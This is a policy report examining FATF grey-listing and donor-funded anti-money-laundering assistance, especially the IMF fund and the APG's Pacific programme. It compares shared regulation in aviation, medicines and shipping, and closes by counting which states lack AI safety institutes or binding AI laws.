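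Pressure can also do harm when a government regulates too much. Venezuela passed a law on non-profit organisations in November 2024, five months after FATF grey-listed it. FATF has said it is especially concerned about how Venezuela oversees these organisations and has urged the government to consider changing parts of the law. The timing does not prove that listing led to the law, but the case shows why FATF's plans now ask countries to protect charities from abuse by terrorists without disrupting their legitimate work.

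Much of the disagreement arises because the list is meant both to warn banks and to encourage reform. Yemen should be listed as a warning, because a bank there may be risky whoever is to blame. But the listing gives the government almost no incentive to reform, since it completed its plan in 2014 and can do nothing to make the country safe enough for FATF to visit. FATF could reduce this problem by publishing separate lists of countries with work left to do and those only waiting for a visit.

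The 2024 criteria leave more of the least developed countries off the grey list. These countries will still receive evaluations and roadmaps, but their regional bodies will have to apply most of the pressure to act on them. The bodies' small secretariats will have more follow-up work, and a finance minister may find a letter from one of them easier to ignore than the prospect of listing.

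## Who pays for technical assistance, and does it work?

Richer countries pay for most of the technical assistance that helps poorer states apply the FATF standards. This assistance includes training, legal drafting, expert advice and computer systems. Some governments provide it themselves, while others pay the IMF or United Nations agencies to do so. The regional bodies mostly find out what their members need and look for a donor. Evaluations of two programmes found that assistance often led to better laws and tools for supervisors. There is much less evidence that it led to more convictions or less laundering. Many trained officials later leave for other jobs. By mid-2025, American assistance was on hold, and the IMF's programme had money but too few people to spend it.

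### The main providers

The IMF set up a fund for this work in 2009 with donors' money. According to the IMF's *AML/CFT Thematic Fund Phase III Sixth Annual Report* (2026), 12 governments have pledged US$37.8 million for the current phase, which began in 2020 and runs until April 2027. Germany and Switzerland pledged the most, and the United States is not among the 12. By the end of April 2026 the fund had spent $30.1 million. About a third went on regional advisers, who each cover a large part of the world. Most of the rest paid for projects in single countries or on single subjects, such as company ownership. The fund spent $7.1 million in the 2025 financial year, a small part of the $382 million the IMF spent on all its advice and training for governments (IMF 2025).

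Experts' time and travel are expensive. *Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism Thematic Fund* (Oomes, Corte Coi and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation commissioned by the IMF, found that a week's visit by one person cost about $15,000 more than doing the same work online. One two-day visit cost almost $10,000 a day. Consultants on short contracts charge about a quarter of the rate for IMF staff, although someone at the IMF still has to supervise them. Project management took as much as 20% of the fund's costs in the 2023 financial year and fell to 10% the next year.

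The IMF is strongest on bank supervision and on how illicit money affects a whole economy. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) works more with police, prosecutors and judges, and posts mentors who work alongside local investigators. The World Bank has worked with about 120 countries on its method for assessing national risks, and it runs a programme with UNODC to recover stolen assets. The European Union sends experts through its Global Facility. Australia, Germany, Luxembourg, New Zealand and the United Kingdom run their own programmes, and some also pay other organisations to provide assistance. In March 2024, for example, ten Pacific delegates travelled to Wellington with British funding to learn from their New Zealand counterparts, according to UNDP's *Pacific Delegation in New Zealand to Strengthen Anti-Corruption Efforts* (2024).

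The total that these providers spend is hard to work out. The IMF has been building a database of other organisations' projects, but it records only each project's country, subject and contact person. Providers may also classify similar work differently, since a course on tracing bribes could count as help against either corruption or money laundering.

### How a regional body finds a donor

The APG has one of the more organised systems for matching donors to members. It works with a voluntary Donors and Providers Group, which has met at least once a year since 2002, according to EY's *Pacific Capacity Development Programme (PACD) Evaluation Report* (2022). Members submit their training needs, and donors explain what they are already doing and where. Pacific members discuss shared problems with donors in a regional session, and each country also meets donors separately. The APG forum in July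 2026 brought together 26 of the 42 members and 13 donors and providers for 31 meetings.

Between forums, the secretariat keeps an assistance plan for each Pacific member, according to APG's *Pacific AML/CFT Assistance Program*. After an evaluation, its staff may visit to help turn the assessors' recommendations into a list of priorities. They did this in Nauru in January 2025 and in the Marshall Islands a month later, with officials from Fiji and the Cook Islands taking part remotely.

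The APG can tell donors what a country needs but cannot require them to fund it. Several Pacific members told EY that some of their priorities had gone unmet, including computer systems for financial intelligence units and training for police, prosecutors and judges.

To improve coordination across the whole network, FATF brought more than 100 representatives of donors, providers, regional bodies and their members to Strasbourg on 14 June 2025. They discussed what makes assistance successful, how neighbouring countries can support each other, and how donors and recipients can coordinate. André Ebanks, premier of the Cayman Islands, said that assistance helps smaller countries strengthen their defences and focus on development. FATF argued that evaluations and grey-listing bring resources to countries that need support, but its account of the meeting includes no figures for the money raised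 or the results.

FATF and the IMF have also discussed a "marketplace" for assistance. The regional bodies would collect their members' requests, and the IMF's database would show what providers were already offering.

### One Pacific programme from request to result

In 2017 New Zealand agreed to give the APG up to NZ$3.6 million over five years to help 11 Pacific members, hoping that better controls would persuade banks to stay in the region. The APG hired a team of three for the Pacific Capacity Development Programme (PACD), and officials visited all 11 countries to ask what they needed. The programme then ran workshops on financial investigations and supervision and hired consultants for particular jobs. It helped Vanuatu set up casino supervision, Tonga write a manual for its supervisors, and Fiji amend its law on financial sanctions.

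The five-year budget included about NZ$1.4 million for assistance and training, and the rest of the grant was for the team, administration and evaluation. The APG spent only NZ$1.0 million of the NZ$1.4 million in that time, because recruitment took longer than planned and the pandemic then closed borders. In 2020–21 it spent NZ$61,000 of a planned NZ$328,000. New Zealand let it use the unspent money in a sixth year. Spending on assistance and training over the first five years came to an average of about NZ$92,000 per country, not counting the team's salaries. By comparison, the IMF's fund spent US$479,000 on its project in Namibia.

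The table shows how many of the 11 countries met three of the programme's goals.

| Goal | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good technical ratings on at least 10 of 13 key Recommendations | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A demonstrated understanding of the country's risks | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| A framework for supervising firms according to risk | 1 | 6 | 6 |

All of this progress had happened by 2020. In the next two years the APG spent more than NZ$400,000 on assistance and training, but no more countries met any of these goals. The pandemic probably explains much of this, because governments had more urgent problems and experts could not travel. Some of the work may also have led to results after 2022, since a new law can take years to pass.

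Law enforcement received the least help. The APG cancelled its main enforcement project because it had trouble finding suitable experts, and the pandemic stopped planned training for the Solomon Islands police. In 2022 only three of the 11 countries had a policy for investigating money laundering and confiscating the proceeds.

Nauru's 2024 evaluation found the same weakness. Its laws were strong, but its police lacked the skills to trace money. Papua New Guinea, another of the 11, was later grey-listed. Nauru's results are consistent with a programme that improved laws more than investigations, but the two cases do not prove that the programme failed, since both countries might have done no better without it.

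EY rated the programme "successful" overall, which seems generous. Most of its scores came from a survey of the 11 members, which had received free help and could hope for more. They gave the programme 4.03 out of 5 for efficiency, despite the unspent money. EY compared the survey answers on impact with the APG's annual reports and lowered that score from 3.82 to 2.82, but it did not adjust the other scores in this way. The lowest score was 2.52, for sustainability, so even the recipients doubted that the benefits would last. MFAT, New Zealand's foreign ministry, agreed that sustainability was "an ongoing challenge". New Zealand has since paid for a second five-year phase.

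### Does assistance change more than the law?

The IMF's fund has also had more success with laws than with practice. The IMF rates each project outcome from 1, not achieved, to 4, fully achieved. Oomes and colleagues calculated the averages for July 2020 to August 2024, including projects still under way:

| Intended outcome | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Laws in line with the FATF standards | 2.6 |
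| Supervision focused on the greatest risks | 2.5 |
| Measures that achieve the results FATF expects | 2.0 |
| A basic understanding of the country's legal and institutional framework | 1.6 |

More recent figures look better, with the IMF rating 79% of the outcomes in completed projects as largely or fully achieved by April 2026. However, the IMF is rating its own work, and the targets are not always informative. Oomes and colleagues found that some projects recorded only a baseline of 0 and a target of 1, without explaining what either number meant in that country.

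Namibia is one of the fund's clearest successes. It passed more than 16 laws with the IMF's help and gained better ratings on 15 Recommendations. But Namibia also spent 28 months on the grey list, which gave its government a strong reason to act. Without the IMF, its own lawyers might still have drafted some of these laws, perhaps more slowly.

The effect of assistance is difficult to separate from other causes because donors often help the countries in most trouble, so a simple comparison could make countries that receive help look worse than those that do not. Selection can also bias the results the other way. The IMF considers a government's commitment before agreeing to a project, so it may choose countries that would have improved anyway.

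A better test would take governments with similar ratings that requested the same help at the same time, and compare those that received it first with any that had to wait. The IMF's fund received 48 requests in the year to April 2026, which may be enough to try this. The comparison would be most convincing if the order in which governments received help did not depend on how committed they seemed. Researchers would still have to wait for full evaluations to see any change in effectiveness ratings.

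Several providers may also have worked in the same country, and each can take credit for the same reform. The people involved can be too optimistic. In a survey for the IMF's 2023 review of its anti-money laundering strategy, some respondents named Haiti as a place where assistance had contributed to significant reforms, though Haiti is still on the grey list. One donor complained to Oomes and colleagues that the fund had no case studies of governments using their new laws against launderers.

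The evaluators and some donors also disagree about which countries should receive help. Oomes and colleagues want the fund to give more priority to countries where money laundering could damage the wider economy. In one case the fund spent a substantial sum on a low-risk country that already had good ratings on 25 of the 40 Recommendations. But donors require a share of the money to go to low-income and lower-middle-income countries, where laundering may matter less to the world economy. The evaluators' approach would probably do more to reduce laundering worldwide, but it could leave the smallest states with fewer people to help them and standards they cannot meet.

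### Why the benefits fade

Staff turnover is a widespread problem. An official who has learned to trace money or assess a bank's controls has skills that private firms also want. In a small agency, one or two people may have attended all the training, so their departure can undo several years of work. About half of the Pacific members told EY that they lacked the systems to retain the benefits of assistance when staff left. Some agencies could not answer EY's questions about the programme because the people who knew the answers had left.

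Providers also duplicate each other's work. Oomes and colleagues found the IMF and UNODC both training judges and prosecutors in one country, although the two had exchanged some information. Another government accepted two organisations' courses on virtual asset firms because both were free and it wanted to see whether the second was better. Many providers expect the recipient to prevent such overlap, but officials may not know what each provider does best and have little reason to refuse a free course. Free courses still take up officials' time, and in some Pacific agencies a workshop can pull the entire office away from its normal work.

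Model laws can save a small country from drafting everything itself. UNODC's *Common Law Model Provisions on AML/CFT and Recovery of Proceeds of Crime* is meant only as a starting point for national law. The APG has also consulted on a model legal framework for Pacific islands, which the Cook Islands is the first to adapt. But a government may copy the text without checking whether it has the courts and agencies to apply it. There is less evidence of this than of staff turnover, but some recipients told both sets of evaluators that the assistance did not fit their circumstances. FATF's standard requires Nauru's rules for banks it does not have, though they could look like careless copying.

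Much technical assistance is timed to the recipient's next evaluation. Oomes and colleagues found that governments were more committed to a project when an evaluation was approaching. The IMF now has a project for Middle Eastern and North African countries preparing for their evaluations, and APG's *Upcoming Training Dates* lists an April 2026 workshop for members whose evaluations begin in 2027 and 2028. A deadline helps officials get their ministers' attention, but it also encourages them to favor work they can finish before the assessors arrive, such as a new regulation, over slower work such as training investigators.

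The APG has started earlier with some members. It went to Vanuatu in August 2024, about two years before the country's next evaluation. It has also made a support visit to Tuvalu, whose evaluation is not due until 2031. The APG says the discussions there were about applying the standards in proportion to Tuvalu's risks. Starting that early gives a country time to decide which rules it needs before drafting them.

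Grey-listed countries can attract more donors than they need. In the year to April 2026, the IMF ended or declined work with some of them, partly because other donors were already doing so much. If FATF now lists fewer of the poorest states, those states may attract less attention from donors.

### What lasts longer

Completed legal reforms are among the most durable results. Oomes and colleagues found that staff turnover harmed these reforms less than it harmed training. A written manual or a tool for scoring banks' risks can also help a new supervisor, as long as the agency keeps using it.

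A country is also more likely to keep up work it can do by itself. Governments can download the World Bank's risk assessment method, including its formulas, for free and use it with or without outside experts. Under the IMF's method, IMF staff and consultants do most of the analysis, using a model that is not freely available. The assessment can be more detailed and independent, but officials may not understand how the IMF reached its conclusions or be able to repeat the exercise. Oomes and colleagues recommended the World Bank's method for low-capacity, low-risk countries. The IMF has since begun simplifying its method.

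Long-term advisers can return to the same agencies and follow up on earlier advice. In the year to April 2026, for example, one adviser helped Samoa, the Solomon Islands and Tonga with new laws and bank supervision. Pacific members strongly prefer this kind of help, and many told EY that the programme had provided too little mentoring. But they used the APG's online mentoring less than expected, perhaps because it could not replace having someone in the office. Neither evaluation tested whether countries with an adviser or mentor achieved better results than similar countries without one.

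Shared systems spread the cost of specialised work and depend less on any one country's staff. Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, built a platform called Taipan for Pacific financial intelligence units. Fiji has used it since 2022, and it now operates in ten Pacific countries, according to Focus Gaming News. Taipan meets part of the need for computer systems that PACD had left unmet, but analysts still need reports to enter into it, and Nauru's local firms had sent none.

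In Central Africa, the IMF can help several countries at once through the regional authority that supervises their banks. In May 2026 it proposed a project for the monetary unions of Central and West Africa that would cost $221,000, less than half of what it spent on Namibia. Such regional projects are cheap per country but more complicated. The IMF says the supervisors' work against money laundering overlaps with their other duties and with regional rules that do not always match the FATF standards.

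Officials can also learn from colleagues in other countries with similar problems. APG's *Pacific AML/CFT Supervisors’ Forum* (2023) reports that New Zealand and Japan paid for a 2023 meeting of 47 supervisors and other specialists from nine Pacific members. The group met again the next year. An IMF adviser has run similar training in Tanzania with the central banks of Eswatini, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda. These contacts give a new supervisor someone to call after the course ends. Most of the evidence for them is that participants value them, and it is unclear how much they change supervision.

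Assistance may have more effect when it supports a condition of an IMF loan. El Salvador, for instance, received help with a law on virtual asset firms that it had to submit under its loan programme. Oomes and colleagues found such links useful but rare. Loan conditions tend to require results that are easy to verify, such as a bill submitted to parliament.

### The aid cuts of 2025–26

The cuts most clearly affected American help. By July 2025, the US Treasury's assistance was on hold and the United States had left several initiatives against corruption and money laundering, according to Oomes and colleagues. UN agencies have also found it harder to raise money, particularly for work against terrorist financing, and the IMF says it is receiving more requests because of other providers' difficulties. Neither source gives a figure for the lost funding or identifies the countries that lost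 help.

Spending by the IMF's own fund fell by 40% in a year, from $7.1 million to $4.3 million, although the fund was not short of money. Canada, France, Japan, Luxembourg, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom all added to their contributions, and the fund held $8.1 million at the end of April 2026. IMF staff had spent more time on urgent projects outside the fund, including some for countries that could pay for the work themselves. Three of the five regional advisers had also retired, leaving vacancies for English-speaking Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and the Americas.

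Because of these problems, the fund could replace little of the help that other providers had withdrawn. Money can move to a new provider quickly, but few experts work in this field, and new advisers need time to learn about the region.

The Pacific still has several committed donors. Australia has promised more money for Taipan, and New Zealand's programme continues to sponsor officials on training courses. APG's *Latest News* lists the next Pacific course for February 2027. The APG's forum had two fewer donors and providers in 2026 than in 2025, and two more members, but such small changes could have many causes.

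The IMF plans to raise the fund's spending to $7.2 million in the year to April 2027, and then replace the fund with one that also covers corruption. To spend that much, the IMF will have to fill the vacant posts and keep its staff from moving to other work.

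## How do other fields regulate where a state has no regulator of its own?

In aviation, medicines and shipping, a small state can leave much of a regulator's work to others. Six Eastern Caribbean states share one aviation authority, which issues licences and inspects airlines for all of them. Many medicines regulators base their approvals on a larger authority's reviews. Most ship registries let private companies inspect their ships. These arrangements go further than the FATF regional bodies, which evaluate and advise but do not regulate. The state remains legally responsible, however, and must do some of the work itself. In the Eastern Caribbean, delays in passing national laws contributed to all six states losing their American safety rating.

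### A shared aviation authority in the Eastern Caribbean

The 1944 Chicago Convention makes each state responsible for overseeing the safety of aircraft on its register and of international aviation within its borders. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the technical standards, audits how well states do this. ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2013) describes regional bodies as a way for states to pool their resources when they cannot afford effective oversight alone.

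Most of these bodies have limited powers. ICAO's *Basic Information about RSOOs and Other Mechanisms* (2025) lists 15 of them and the level of work each reports doing, from advice and coordination up to acting for its members. Only three report any work at the highest level: the European Union's agency, a body for former Soviet states, and a West African one that reports only issuing regulations at that level. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office, which counts Nauru among its ten members, mostly works at the lower levels. Ratajczyk notes in a dissertation on these bodies that the European and former Soviet ones can make legally binding decisions on some safety matters.

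The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA) does more for its members than most regional bodies. Since December 2004 it has regulated aviation in Grenada, Dominica, Saint Lucia, Antigua and Barbuda, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. These six states together have fewer than 600,000 people. McPhail (2017), then head of the ECCAA, said in a presentation titled *The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority* that none of them could support an authority alone. The states already shared a language, a currency and a supreme court, which made it easier to share a regulator. McPhail also counted the inspectors' freedom from political direction as an advantage.

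The treaty establishing the authority, reproduced in Grenada Parliament's *Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority Agreement Act* (2004), let it issue licences and certificates, enforce the rules and impose fines. But it could only recommend new regulations, which each state then had to make. The governments also kept control of the budget and senior appointments. Each government appoints one board member, and the heads of government choose the director general.

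The authority can charge the industry it regulates, which the FATF regional bodies cannot do. It collects fees for licences and services to airports, and from aircraft that use its navigation facilities in the upper airspace. If these fees do not cover its costs, the member states must make up the difference, and some fell behind on their payments. The Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States' *Communiqué* (2020), issued after an emergency meeting, records a promise by the heads of government to settle all their arrears. They also considered copying Antigua and Barbuda, which sets aside airport or other fees to pay its share.

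### How six states lost one rating

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates whether foreign authorities oversee their airlines to ICAO's standards. The region's new authority had earned Category 1, the passing grade, by March 2006 (Searchlight 2006). In 2019 the FAA reviewed the authority again and made 14 recommendations. The authority quickly dealt with 11 of them, but the other three needed new laws in every member state.

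Those laws were still unfinished when the FAA (2020) downgraded the states to Category 2 on 8 May. Their airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. The downgrade covered all six states, although an official quoted in Searchlight's *ECCAA aims to return to Tier One status* (2022) said that some may have met the standards while others were well below them. Montserrat, a British territory in the same regional organisation, kept Category 1 because the United Kingdom oversees its aviation, according to ch-aviation.

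The fixes took years, partly because an amendment to the treaty takes effect only when every member has accepted it. In December 2022, Caribbean National Weekly's *Grenada Parliament approves amendments to 2004 Civil Aviation Act* (2022) reported that Grenada was about to become only the second state to pass the necessary changes. That month, Sciacchitano reminded ministers in *Remarks by the Council President of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)* (2022) that they had committed to giving the authority proper funding and powers, and that it still had regulations to draft.

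The amended treaty (Saint Lucia Attorney General's Chambers, *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia (2023)*, 2023) lets the authority make regulations itself, but it must consult every state first. The regulations have full force only once each state has taken the steps needed to give them legal effect, so one slow government can still delay a rule for everyone. *Evaluation of the Regional Portfolio of the NACC Office* (Farice and Louis, 2023), an internal ICAO evaluation, therefore overstates the change when it describes the director general as now authorised to pass legislation.

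The Daily Herald's *LIAT eyes servicing US territories once FAA Cat. 1 status restored* (2025) reported that the downgrade was still keeping the regional airline LIAT out of US territories five years later. Antigua News Room's *ECCAA Says Process Toward Category One Restoration Now Advancing* (undated, but written during a US government shutdown) reported the director general as saying that the regulatory reforms were complete. The authority was waiting for a preliminary FAA visit and then the assessment.

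### What the ICAO audits show

ICAO's scores give the share of its audit questions on which a state's oversight is satisfactory. ECCAA's *E/CAR/CATG Main Priorities and Focus Areas* (2024) compares the results from 2019 and 2023:

| Area | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation of the authority | 40% | 40% |
| Legislation and regulations | 59% | 73% |
| Licensing of personnel | 34% | 73% |
| Aircraft operations | 42% | 69% |
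| Airworthiness | 77% | 92% |
| Air navigation services | 9% | 46% |

These audits came 15 and 19 years after the states set up the authority, so they cannot show what pooling achieved. They are better evidence about the help the authority received between them. ICAO ran a special assistance programme for the authority, with support from Canada, Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago and the United States. In 2022 ICAO declared that a significant safety concern, its most serious kind of audit finding, had been resolved. But the downgrade also gave the governments a strong reason to act, and its effect cannot be separated from that of the assistance using the scores.

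The results for air navigation, which includes air traffic control and weather services, show both the benefits and the limits of a shared staff. *Analysis of ANS USOAP Results for the Eastern Caribbean* (Méndez, 2024) reports that all six states scored 86% for the qualifications and training of technical staff but zero for specific operating regulations. Even the staffing score needs some caution, because ICAO's *Proposal for Sharing ANS Human Resources* found that Eastern Caribbean states still struggled to fill every air navigation specialty with trained and experienced people.

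Barbados, a neighbour with its own regulator, scored 50% for air navigation in 2013, slightly more than the six states scored ten years later. Trinidad and Tobago scored 64% in 2017. The dates are too far apart for a fair comparison, but the scores are no evidence that pooling put the six ahead of their neighbours. It would be fairer to compare the six with what each could have managed alone, which by McPhail's account was very little.

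### Medicines approved on another regulator's review

Before a medicine goes on sale, a regulator should check that it works, that its benefits outweigh its risks and that the factory makes it consistently. A full review needs doctors, chemists and statisticians, whom many small states lack. Repeating the review in every country also adds little if a competent authority has already examined the same evidence.

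The World Health Organization (WHO) encourages regulatory reliance, in which a regulator gives significant weight to another authority's assessment when making its own decision. Under WHO's 2021 guidance, the relying regulator remains responsible for that decision. National law must allow the practice, and the regulator chooses which authorities to rely on. To help with this choice, WHO evaluates regulators and publishes a list of those that meet its standards for particular functions. The first three, listed in October 2023, were those of Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland.

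Under WHO's collaborative registration procedure, a national regulator can rely on WHO's assessment of a product such as an HIV medicine. WHO first assesses the medicine and inspects the factory. The manufacturer then applies to the national regulator and confirms that it is offering the same product. With the manufacturer's consent, WHO gives the regulator its unpublished assessment and inspection reports. The regulator checks them against the application, considers local conditions and aims to decide within 90 days.

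Small states can share this checking too. The Caribbean Regulatory System, a unit of the region's public health agency, reviews medicines that a trusted authority has already approved. It confirms that the version offered is the same and recommends it to governments in the region, which make the final decision. The Eastern Caribbean states can use this system for medicines, though they have given their aviation authority much stronger powers.

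A state that relies on a foreign regulator's assessment of a medicine still has to do several things itself. It has to consider whether local clinics can use the medicine safely and whether it will keep in the local climate, since a medicine tested for storage in Europe may not last as long in hot, humid conditions. Once the medicine is on sale, someone must license importers and pharmacies and collect reports of side effects. Someone must also test suspicious samples and organise recalls, because the foreign assessment cannot reveal whether a later batch is fake or contaminated.

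This local work failed in The Gambia in 2022. Investigators there linked the deaths of at least 70 children to contaminated syrups imported from India, although Indian authorities disputed the contamination. The Gambia had no laboratory able to test the syrups, so it had to send samples abroad. A government inquiry found that the country's medicines agency had not registered the syrups before they were imported. Reliance did not cause this failure, since no trusted authority had reviewed the syrups for the Gambian market. But reliance would not have prevented it either, because it speeds up the approval of good medicines and does not stop unregistered ones at the border.

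Reliance also spreads mistakes, because regulators that rely on another authority will probably miss any danger it misses. This risk is usually worth taking for a state that could not have done a full review itself, provided it can act quickly when the authority changes its decision.

### Ships inspected by private companies

A ship has the nationality of the state where it is registered, known as its flag state. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, that state must effectively control the ship's technical condition and crewing. SOLAS, the main safety treaty for merchant ships, lets the flag state delegate surveys to outside organisations but requires it to guarantee that the surveys are complete and efficient. Since 2015 an international code has set conditions for these organisations and for how flag states oversee them.

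The organisations are mostly classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and the American Bureau of Shipping. They began by rating ships for insurers and now set technical standards, survey ships during construction and service, and issue certificates for governments. They have surveyors in ports around the world, which even a rich flag state would find expensive to match. The shipowner pays for the surveys, so the state needs to spend little.

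The arrangement let small states run very large open registries, which accept ships whose owners have little other connection with the country. The registries of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together cover more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage. The Marshall Islands has about 42,000 people, and a private company based in Virginia runs its registry.

Open registries compete for ships, and their income depends on how many they attract. A registry that insists on costly repairs may lose the owner to another flag. The owner also usually chooses the classification society and can threaten to change it. Some registries and societies resisted these pressures because a poor safety record would drive away careful owners and insurers. Others accepted ships that stricter registries would have refused, so two ships with the same certificates could be in very different condition.

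The Marshall Islands case shows that even a reputable ship registry can delegate too much. The *Deepwater Horizon*, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers, was registered there. The US Coast Guard's 2011 investigation concluded that the Marshall Islands had effectively given up its inspection duties by leaving them to classification societies, a criticism the Marshall Islands disputed. Its merchant ships have generally done well in port inspections, so the case is better evidence of weak oversight of the inspectors than of a bad fleet.

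As a second check, a government can inspect foreign ships that enter its ports and detain unsafe ones, whatever flag they fly. Since 1982 maritime authorities in Europe have coordinated these inspections under the Paris Memorandum, which Canada later joined. Similar agreements cover other regions. Inspectors choose ships partly by age, type and the past performance of the flag, the company and the classification society. They carry out about 17,000 inspections a year under the Paris agreement, and in recent years roughly 4% have led to detention.

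The Paris authorities also sort flags into white, grey and black lists based on how often they have detained each flag's ships over three years. They generally inspect ships from white-listed flags less often. They inspect ships from flags with bad records more often, and can ban them from the region's ports after repeated detentions. This gives shipowners and registries a commercial reason to improve. The lists are based on the condition of individual ships, whereas FATF adds a country to its grey list after an evaluation of the country's whole system.

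Port inspection corrects only part of the problem. An inspector has a few hours on board and cannot repeat a full structural survey. Inspections also miss ships that avoid strict ports. Many of the old tankers that carry sanctioned oil change flags often, and some claim a registration that the supposed flag state never granted. A small state may not know that a ship is falsely claiming its flag.

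### Who is responsible, and what the state still needs

The table compares the three arrangements. Its entries on staff and capacity are judgments based on the cases above, because no international rule sets a minimum number of officials.

| | Shared aviation authority | Reliance on another medicines regulator | Private ship inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible in law | Each member state | The relying regulator and its government | The flag state |
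| Minimum staff at home | Lawyers to put shared rules into national law, and people to run airports and air traffic services | A few assessors, plus staff for imports, side effects and recalls | A small office that can audit the inspectors, investigate accidents and remove ships from the register |
| National capacity | Replaces national inspectors but builds a regional staff | Can build it if officials study the reports | Mostly replaces it |

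Legal responsibility does not guarantee that a victim can recover money. The original Eastern Caribbean treaty gave the shared authority immunity from court proceedings unless it waived that immunity. Courts have also reached different conclusions about the liability of classification societies. After the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, French courts held the Italian society that had certified it liable, and France's highest court upheld this in 2012. In the same year, an American appeals court rejected Spain's claim against the American Bureau of Shipping over the *Prestige*, which sank in 2002. The flag states were Malta and the Bahamas, but the main court cases concerned private companies.

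In aviation and shipping, outsiders that control access do much of the enforcement. The FAA can stop a foreign airline from adding routes to the United States, and a port can hold a ship until its owner repairs it. No outsider has a directly equivalent power over states that rely on foreign regulators' decisions about medicines. WHO can rate a regulator as weak, but it cannot keep out the unsafe medicines that the regulator lets in. Other governments also have less reason to intervene, because most of the harm falls on patients in the regulator's own country.

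Pooling has the best chance of building lasting expertise, because inspectors can specialise and gain experience across six states. It still needs competitive pay. Farice and Louis found that government aviation departments in the wider region had high turnover because salaries were too low. Reliance can also train people, but only if the regulator gets the full assessment and has someone with time to read it, since an official who only checks that a foreign approval exists will learn very little.

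Private inspection builds the least national expertise because the surveyors work for someone else and may never visit the flag state. The government may have nobody checking the company that runs its registry, as in Nauru. Such a state could use some of its registry income to hire one or two experienced surveyors, who could re-inspect a sample of ships and question the societies whose reports did not match their findings.

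## Which states have no body to oversee AI, and what goes undone there?

About 154 of the 193 UN member states have neither an AI safety institute nor a binding AI law with a named enforcer. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks, usually without power to license or punish anyone. A state without one can rely on other countries for much of this testing, as small medicines regulators do for drug reviews. But it still needs officials at home who can check how its banks, hospitals and ministries use AI, and investigate when someone is harmed. Some computing and some criminal groups have moved to places with weaker controls, but there is no well-documented case of a leading AI developer moving to escape safety rules.

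### How many states have an institute or an AI law?

No international organisation appears to publish a complete list of AI oversight bodies, so any total has to combine partial lists. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists institutes in ten countries and the European Union. Germany announced its own institute at the end of August 2026. The EU's AI Office acts for all 27 member states, so these twelve bodies cover 36 countries.

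Fewer places have a binding law on AI and an authority to enforce it. The EU has its AI Act, and China's Cyberspace Administration enforces rules on generative AI. South Korea's framework law took effect in January 2026. Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed AI laws in late 2025 that put a ministry in charge.

| | Where | UN members covered |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | 36 |
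| Seat in the institutes' international network | The same, without Germany and India | 35 |
| Binding AI law with a named enforcer | China, EU, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Vietnam | At least 31 |
| An institute, a law or both | | At least 39 |
| Neither | | At most 154 |

The figure of 154 depends on what counts as a binding law. Counting looser laws, such as Peru's 2023 act promoting the use of AI, would lower it slightly. The 154 states also differ widely in regulatory capacity. Switzerland and New Zealand have strong banking, health and privacy regulators that can deal with many uses of AI under existing law, while South Sudan and Haiti have far less capacity.

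Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's account of the network's July meeting in Seoul, lists ten members. Kenya is the only one in Africa, and there are none in Latin America or the Middle East. In Seoul the network completed its first guidance on good practice, which is meant for independent evaluators as well as governments.

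UNESCO supports a separate network for authorities that supervise AI. It is recruiting in regions that the institutes' network barely reaches. *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026), a newsletter from the Chinese university SUFE, reports that an information session was held in Libreville on 31 March 2026 to introduce Gabonese officials to the network. UNESCO also has a project on AI supervision with the Dutch authority for digital infrastructure. Such work could help a data protection office or telecoms regulator take on AI, but attending a session gives it no new powers.

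More countries have a national AI strategy than a body to enforce AI rules. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a strategy, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, said in July 2025 that 85% of countries had no AI policy or strategy. That implies fewer strategies than the OECD's database of AI policies seems to suggest, since the database covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations (see its entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)*, 2026), but the two probably count different things. The number of national strategies is also rising, particularly among lower-income economies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A strategy mostly records what a government hopes to do,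 and many do not specify who will carry out inspections.

### The figure of 118 countries

In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries had joined none of the seven international AI initiatives it examined, which included the OECD's principles and the declarations from the first two AI safety summits. The United Nations panel used the same number in July 2026, citing the UN's trade and development agency, so the 2024 count still seems to be the latest.

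The count of 118 countries is now out of date. Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum open to every member state. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. *29 Nations Sign Pact Establishing Global AI Cooperation Body* (2026), an article by the compliance company Nemko Digital, counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the signatories. Some of these were very likely among the 118.

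The number of initiatives a country had joined did not measure its oversight at home. A country could join all seven without hiring an inspector, and one that had joined none could still have a good banking supervisor.

### What a state needs at home

AI oversight involves several jobs, and a state without developers does not need to do all of them itself.

| Job | Can the state take it from abroad? |
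|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Mostly, except for local languages and local kinds of misuse |
| Supervising use in banks, hospitals and government | No, though foreign test results help |
| Receiving incident reports | Partly: others can analyse them, but people need somewhere local to report |
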